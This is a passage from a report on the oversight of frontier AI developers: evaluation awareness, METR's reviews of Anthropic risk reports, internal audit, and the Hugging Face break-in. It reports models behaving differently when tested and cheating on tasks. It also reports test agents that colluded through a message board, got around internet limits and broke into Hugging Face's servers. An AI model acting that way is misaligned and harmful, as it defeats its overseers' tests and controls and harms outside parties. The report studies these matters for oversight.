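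OpenAI's more recent results point in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study that compared how well six OpenAI models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations during real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, but only 5% to 24% of real ones. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. Models that guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that the real cases only roughly matched the test.

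*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to matter to anyone relying on the lower figure.

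More realistic tests may help. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Its conversations then rose from 4.6% to 32.8% on a measure of how well they pass for real use, but the tested models' rate of cheating didn't change significantly. The models may not have been changing their behavior for the old tests, or the new tests may still not have been convincing enough.

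### METR's three answers for one model

A model can also spoil a measurement by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. This happened in June 2026 when METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

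The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

None of these answers is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It instead used other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the general trend in AI progress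 to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected similar misconduct in its own use of the model and told METR about it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have become better at avoiding detection. Evaluators would then again have a clean result that they couldn't interpret. METR thinks they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to interpret it, and that tests before release wouldn't be enough on their own.

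### The argument over deeper access

Apollo Research, a British evaluator that specialises in deception by AI models, argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators can no longer rely on black-box tests for this kind of risk. It wants them to have at least:

- the raw chain of thought
- permission to train the model further
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- the model's internal activity as it produces an answer

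Apollo Research also wants evaluators to be able to use any method a developer has for suppressing a model's awareness of tests. Anthropic used such a method on Claude Opus 4.6 and found a modest increase in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with harmful instructions. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment through an ordinary customer account. Apollo Research proposes a general rule that outside evaluators get the same access as a developer's own testers unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

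Apollo Research would benefit from this rule, since it tests models for the leading developers. It also goes beyond the evidence when it tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness always affects their results. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't, but found that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. The request for equal access is easier to defend, because if a developer needed to look inside a model to support a safety claim, an outsider will probably need to do the same to check it.

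The main objection is security. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) accepts that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations but warns that it is also the riskiest. Someone who can observe a model's internal activity in detail may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. Each additional person with access could also leak information. A developer whose model could help someone attack computer networks has good reason to worry, and the danger would extend well beyond its profits.

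But evaluators can test a model without taking a copy of its weights. They can send instructions to the model on the developer's servers or work at the developer's offices. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive tests, though it leaves the technical details to future research. These arrangements would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer would control the equipment that evaluators depend on and would still decide whether to let them in. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside access was often limited to black-box testing and remained at the developers' discretion, though government institutes, METR and Apollo Research had a few deeper arrangements.

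## Internal audit and board committees inside AI companies

A company's own auditors and directors are already entitled to see most of its records and speak to most of its staff, while outside evaluators have to negotiate for access. Auditors and directors also remain after an outside evaluation ends. Banks and listed companies have long relied on them to check how well managers control risk. Judging by what they publish, AI developers have been slower to do so.

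### Three lines, one release

Many companies divide the work of managing risk into "three lines". When an AI developer is preparing to release a model, the research leads and product managers are the first line. They are responsible for the risk as well as the product, so they test the model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests and decide how customers will access it.

The second line consists of risk, legal and compliance staff. They advise the first line and challenge it, for example by asking why nobody tested the model with internet access.

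Internal audit is the third line of defense. Auditors check whether anyone answered the question the second line raised, and whether the tests were good enough to support a release. They can attend meetings, interview staff or hire an outside red team. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

The board needs a report from internal audit because most of its members work part-time and learn about the company from its executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives have the information. For example, the chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is safe enough to release, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that judgement.

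The scheme can fail at each step. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett warns that two teams may each assume the other is handling a risk, and that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. He found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions may have been wrong.

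### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, thinks frontier developers should adopt the third line anyway. The people who test a model during training are often the people who build it. They want to release it and may unknowingly play down a worrying result.

Safety frameworks are documents in which developers say how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could check whether staff had taken the commitment seriously or only completed the required steps.

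Internal audit could also keep the board better informed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Board members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett admits it is hard to tell whether an internal auditor would have changed anything.

The third benefit is that internal auditors could give staff a way to report misconduct. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. An internal auditor is outside the research lead's chain of command but still inside the company, so the engineer could report the problem without leaking dangerous information. Auditors don't usually handle such reports, however.

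Schuett also describes three limitations. First, audits take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. Second, senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Third, few people understand both auditing and AI. This shortage may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Even the specialists in the UK's sandbagging game did badly at first, and a corporate auditor new to AI would probably struggle more.

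### How a developer could set one up

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the head of audit proposes an audit plan for roughly the next 12 months and the board approves it. The board's approval gives the auditors a mandate that doesn't depend on the managers they examine.

The audit plan could cover the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. Auditors of the model might check whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves. Auditors of the systems might check whether an alarm goes off when someone tries to copy the weights, and whether anyone responds. Auditors of governance would check who can approve a release and whether that person gets the right information. The governance audit would be the cheapest of the three because auditors could do much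 of it through interviews and documents, but a company with good documents can still have bad practices. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched.

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The British online bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit team and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. A developer could also recruit auditors from its own safety staff, but they would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had helped design.

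Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. An AI developer may hesitate to include its model weights for fear of theft. Gomez and colleagues suggest isolated environments, time limits and monitored sessions. If the developer still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

Most companies audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit could be three releases out of date before the next one. They propose extra six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or a sudden change, and automated checks for controls that produce a steady stream of data. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety team's time. Gomez and colleagues weigh these options largely by analogy with other industries, so developers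 would have to find out for themselves which work.

### What the frameworks promise

Few developers have publicly committed to any of this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, several of them about oversight. Five of the companies show how uneven the commitments are:

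| Developer | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Executive risk officer | Oversight body outside the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework mentions independent internal audit, though the framework doesn't make clear whether the auditors would judge AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedures. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, had a clearly described board committee for these risks.

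These scores measure what a company includes in its framework, so a zero doesn't prove that it has no auditors. Amazon and Meta both scored zero, although Schuett wrote in an earlier paper that most big technology companies have an internal audit team. He added that these teams often neglect the risks AI poses to society, which may be why the frameworks don't mention the teams.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers lag on governance because they haven't adopted practices that already exist. Banks have long known how to run a risk committee, though nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well. The gap remained in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to have its safety framework audited. Two months later, both Google and Meta signed the White House accord, which includes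 a pledge on board committees.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its committee in May 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling superhuman AI, had left and OpenAI had broken up their team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling" to get computing power. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024), the first committee had three board members and six employees, including Altman, so it was reviewing safeguards that some of its own members were responsible for.

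After a 90-day review, OpenAI's safety committee recommended that the company replace it with a more independent one. Altman and the other employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, alongside Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reports that OpenAI's leaders must brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and that the committee and the full board can delay a release until the leaders have dealt with the committee's concerns. The committee had already reviewed the o1-preview model before launch.

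The power to delay a release was not entirely new. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight* describes earlier guidelines that already let the board block a model that executives considered safe. Now four directors had the specific job of deciding when to use that power. HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza “indipendente”* questions their independence because they also sat on the company's full board.

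The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its commercial arm under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The terms kept the committee within the nonprofit that controls the company and confirmed that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. Kolter could sit on the nonprofit's board but could only observe meetings of the commercial company's board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors had to consider its mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.

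Outsiders cannot easily tell how the committee has used its authority. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the committee may have insisted on the decision, approved it or only heard about it.

Another gap lies between the committee and the staff. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, reviewing test results and recommending what to do. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants removed. The committee can then review the leaders' decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. But OpenAI's framework describes no internal auditor to tell the committee whether those reports are reliable. The directors depend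 largely on executives to learn when they should step in.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. His appointment may help, because an expert can ask better questions about a briefing and may notice what is missing from it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which a confidential committee can't supply on its own.

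### Anthropic's trust and scaling officer

Anthropic divides oversight between its board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the directors. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company consults the trust on changes to its safety policy. Before deploying a model, it also sends the trust its decision to deploy and its reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The trust's power over board seats gives directors a reason to listen, but the framework doesn't let the trust veto a particular release.

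An executive called the responsible scaling officer approves training and deployment decisions and makes sure the policy has enough staff and money. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a first-line or second-line job. The difference matters because an officer who approves a release and then checks whether it followed the policy is checking their own decision.

The officer also receives anonymous reports from staff who think the company has broken its policy. Anthropic promised to protect these staff from retaliation and to create a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Stelling and colleagues scored these commitments at 90%, compared with 25% for OpenAI. Staff can use a reporting channel to tell the board things that executives would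 rather it didn't know, but only if they notice the problem and trust the channel.

Anthropic has since issued version 3 of its policy, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues gave the company credit for explaining its reasons at length. Still, an internal overseer who checks compliance with a policy has less to enforce when the company weakens it.

### Dependence and access

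Directors and internal auditors get their pay from the company and much of their information from its managers. They could gather information independently by demanding records and questioning staff themselves, but they may not know what to ask for. A director who has approved a series of launches may also be reluctant to discover that one was a mistake.

Outside evaluators have their own disadvantages. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement that puts a six-person Apollo Research team inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An internal auditor, by contrast, can return the next quarter to check whether managers have fixed a fault, which the FAA neglected to do. Directors also have a legal duty to oversee the company and, unlike outside evaluators, can replace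 its executives.

A board may find its formal powers difficult to use. After OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, he returned and two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, stepped down. Later directors might reasonably conclude that they could lose their seats if they confront a popular chief executive.

A legal settlement can impose an outside monitor whom the company can't dismiss at will. In 2012, the bank HSBC avoided prosecution in the United States over failures to stop money laundering by accepting, among other terms, a monitor for five years. HSBC paid for the monitor, who had extensive access to the bank and reported to the authorities. Prosecutors could revive the charges if the bank broke the agreement, so its managers had a much stronger reason to act on the monitor's criticism than on an internal audit's. The public gained less, because an appeals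 court in 2017 reversed a federal judge's 2016 order to release a redacted version of one of the monitor's reports.

Such monitors are usually appointed after the harm, and a prosecutor or regulator needs a legal case before it can demand one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A settlement could include a monitor, but the two sides would need to decide at the outset whether the public may read the monitor's reports.

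## Outside reviews of developers' risk assessments

A developer that thinks its model is safe enough to use can explain why in a risk report, and outsiders can then check its argument and evidence. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but it often needed evidence from outside the report to reach that conclusion.

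### Checking an argument or building one

A reviewer checks whether the developer's argument is sound, whereas an independent assessor starts with a question, such as whether a company could lose control of its AI agents, and collects evidence to answer it.

Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because it did badly on a test about pathogens. A reviewer who reads only the developer's documents might notice that the questions measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. But if the developer's staff wrote poor prompts, that reviewer may never learn that the model could have done better. An assessor who runs new tests might discover this, but may not know about strange behaviour that the developer saw in an earlier checkpoint, and so may not think to test for it.

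In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry group of AI developers divides the work of outsiders into three functions:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own assessment. The outsider can rerun tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusion.
- Robustness work examines the same safety claims with methods that the outsider chooses, including attacks on the safeguards.
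- Supplementation gives the developer expertise it lacks, for example when biosecurity specialists design a test for it.

How well outside reviewers can confirm a developer's risk assessment depends heavily on what the developer shares. To rerun a test, they need a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the model's answers will still vary from run to run. If they only read the test's design, they can't see faults that appear when it runs. A reviewer who only follows the developer's reasoning learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, but they may perform differently under stress.

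Robustness work avoids some of these problems because the outsider observes the model's behavior. But it takes more time, and the Forum warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality and that even expert attackers can miss things. Supplementation, such as a biologist writing a test for a company, may greatly improve the developer's tests, but it doesn't give the public a second opinion on the company's conclusion.

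### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind in the summer of 2025, as a trial. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises the argument. Anthropic claimed that the risk from two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible. It went through nine ways a model might do such damage, such as hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or distorting decisions inside a major government. It also gave three general reasons for reassurance:

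- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote a review in parallel, and Anthropic published it alongside METR's. METR saw a draft of the internal review, an unredacted copy of the risk report, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behavior, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. METR also had permission to ask Apollo Research what Apollo had noticed when testing an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

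METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training and that METR knew about every unusual ability that would affect the risk. Anthropic completed the list, but METR couldn't publish the answers. To check them, METR planned private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers, which is reassuring but not a strong test.

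The written questions were more effective, including one about the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning but still have them. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

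Anthropic's redactions to the public version were fairly small and mostly concerned training methods and differences between models. METR thought they struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and openness. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one, so readers could at least see where text had been removed.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. It was less convinced that Anthropic would have noticed bad intentions in a more capable model. It thought a model could learn to conceal such intentions and recognise tests by habit, without ever reasoning about either in writing. It also thought Anthropic had given too much weight to auditing games like the one with the planted reward-model flaw. The flaws in those games were broad and easy to trigger, and some of the auditors could search the training data, so their success was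 weak evidence that auditors would find rarer or subtler problems.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had by then dealt with many of METR's objections.

### Evidence that arrives after release

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a similar report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests of the model's conduct had missed, which suggested they might have missed more. Evaluation awareness may have made those tests less sensitive.

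METR added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer is right to consider this record, but Anthropic didn't have it when deciding whether to release the model. There would also be no such record for a model used only inside a company.

### Sixteen members of staff

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect in February 2026, provides for regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes a plan to publish one every three to six months and to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews from outsiders. METR reviewed one section of the first report, on the risk that AI could automate research and so speed up dangerous discoveries.

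METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, is the most critical of its reviews. METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Anthropic had argued that the model was not close to doing the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and it treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. But Opus 4.6 already scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to show how close it was, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

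The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 40% or at one in a thousand would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low. A larger survey with the same options would not have fixed this, so METR rated the sample size a minor issue and the lack of lower-probability options a significant one. A significant issue was one that created real doubt about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion.

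METR also doubted that the employees could judge this well. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's own estimates. It was especially doubtful when people who hadn't spent much time with a model estimated the most it could do.

The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger precautions, and employees read in its opening line that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the table might lead employees to understate what the model could do, but rated the framing a minor issue.

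Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic sent them direct messages and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. The method could also bias the results, because Anthropic looked for misunderstandings only among the worrying answers and would have missed any that had produced a reassuring one.

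One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In METR's corrected version, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not say.

METR had two further objections that a better survey would not have resolved. First, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in fields like biology or cybersecurity. METR thought it probably would, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between AI and human experts in several fields. Second, Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously, bringing much of the danger of full automation.

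Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research in the fields that mattered, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. Anthropic had also privately shared useful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

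### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic could have vetoed the May review under an agreement that METR described as part of a pilot, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the account of the missing answer and to clarify that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR therefore published an updated review without those two objections, but recommended that readers use the original. The larger objections stayed in both versions. METR suggested that future surveys offer an answer such as "below 1%", include more people and use neutral wording. It also wanted Anthropic to report other signs of faster progress, such as efficiency gains in its algorithms.

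METR's review took two months from the first shared documents to publication in May, and it applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic already had more powerful models by then. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company first had models of its Mythos class in February.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had outgrown its best tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a new threshold for automated AI research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company would reach this threshold when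 AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. This does not require full automation, so it is consistent with METR's objection from May, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

### The reviews of October and November

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on Anthropic's internal version. The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight", and METR had seen more for the 2025 pilot. Anthropic again had a veto and the right to redact, and again removed nothing. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. The review does not show whether Anthropic had fixed the faults METR found in May, because those were in a different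 section.

On 5 November METR returned to automated research, this time with much better access. Rodriguez reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and information about how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewing the people who build them. Anthropic has also given METR a place inside the company since October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already, although Anthropic had said it did not believe they had.

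METR could dispute that claim because it had conducted its own study as well as reviewing Anthropic's August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published the same day, estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself had caused most of the speed-up. From the report alone, METR could have questioned Anthropic's reasoning about the threshold, but it would not have had a competing estimate.

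This time Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact. It let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose this, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they mostly have to take METR's word on the causes of the speed-up.

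Some of the published evidence deserves the same caution that METR applied in May. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR collected these estimates through informal polls and interviews. They are far above its estimate of a twofold company-wide speed-up, so either individual productivity is a poor guide to overall progress or the employees overestimated their gains.

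### Four companies at once

METR had tried a broader independent assessment earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March, and whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, and designed the assessment so that it could be repeated at intervals instead of waiting for a model release.

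Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also shared private information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the results of an earlier red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic. It organised the evidence around whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

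METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the report's conclusions. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

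METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop over the following months.

METR disclosed the compromises behind the report. A company could leave the exercise without public notice until it had approved the release of its private information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another one started and then dropped out. The companies could also remove or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

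METR made some of these choices because it needs good relations with the companies. It depends on them more for access to their models than for money. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no compensation for this work, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. In August, it reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

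### What the criticism changed

METR's reviews improved what Anthropic wrote. The best example is the 2025 question about pressure on the chain of thought, which led Anthropic to discover that it had given a wrong or at least doubtful answer. The May review exposed a misreported survey result that outsiders could not have found, since METR learned about the missing answer in private correspondence.

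Examples of a review changing a decision about a model are harder to find. The first three reviews covered models that customers were already using. The last two covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but METR didn't publish those reviews until October and November. By then, The Indian Express reports, Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models. METR also never rated an objection in the 2025 pilot or the May review as critical, its term for a fault serious enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. So nobody knows what Anthropic would do if METR told it that a model was too dangerous to use.

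The November disagreement comes closest to a test. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. If it has already crossed the threshold, those precautions are due now. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. But the threshold is part of Anthropic's own policy, which METR has no power to enforce.

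Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thought it should at least request one for the next.

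## The independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Besides reviewing risks at Anthropic, METR helped in the summer of 2026 to explain an attack that had already happened. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done.

### From the attack to the reports

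The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack on a target program. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow an attack. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service.

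| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests after repairing damage from an earlier run |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a message board and get around the limits on internet access |
| 10 July | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, until the company shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
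| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

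OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials its agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI said the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

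### Three investigators, six days

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. They describe the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by the team's estimate.

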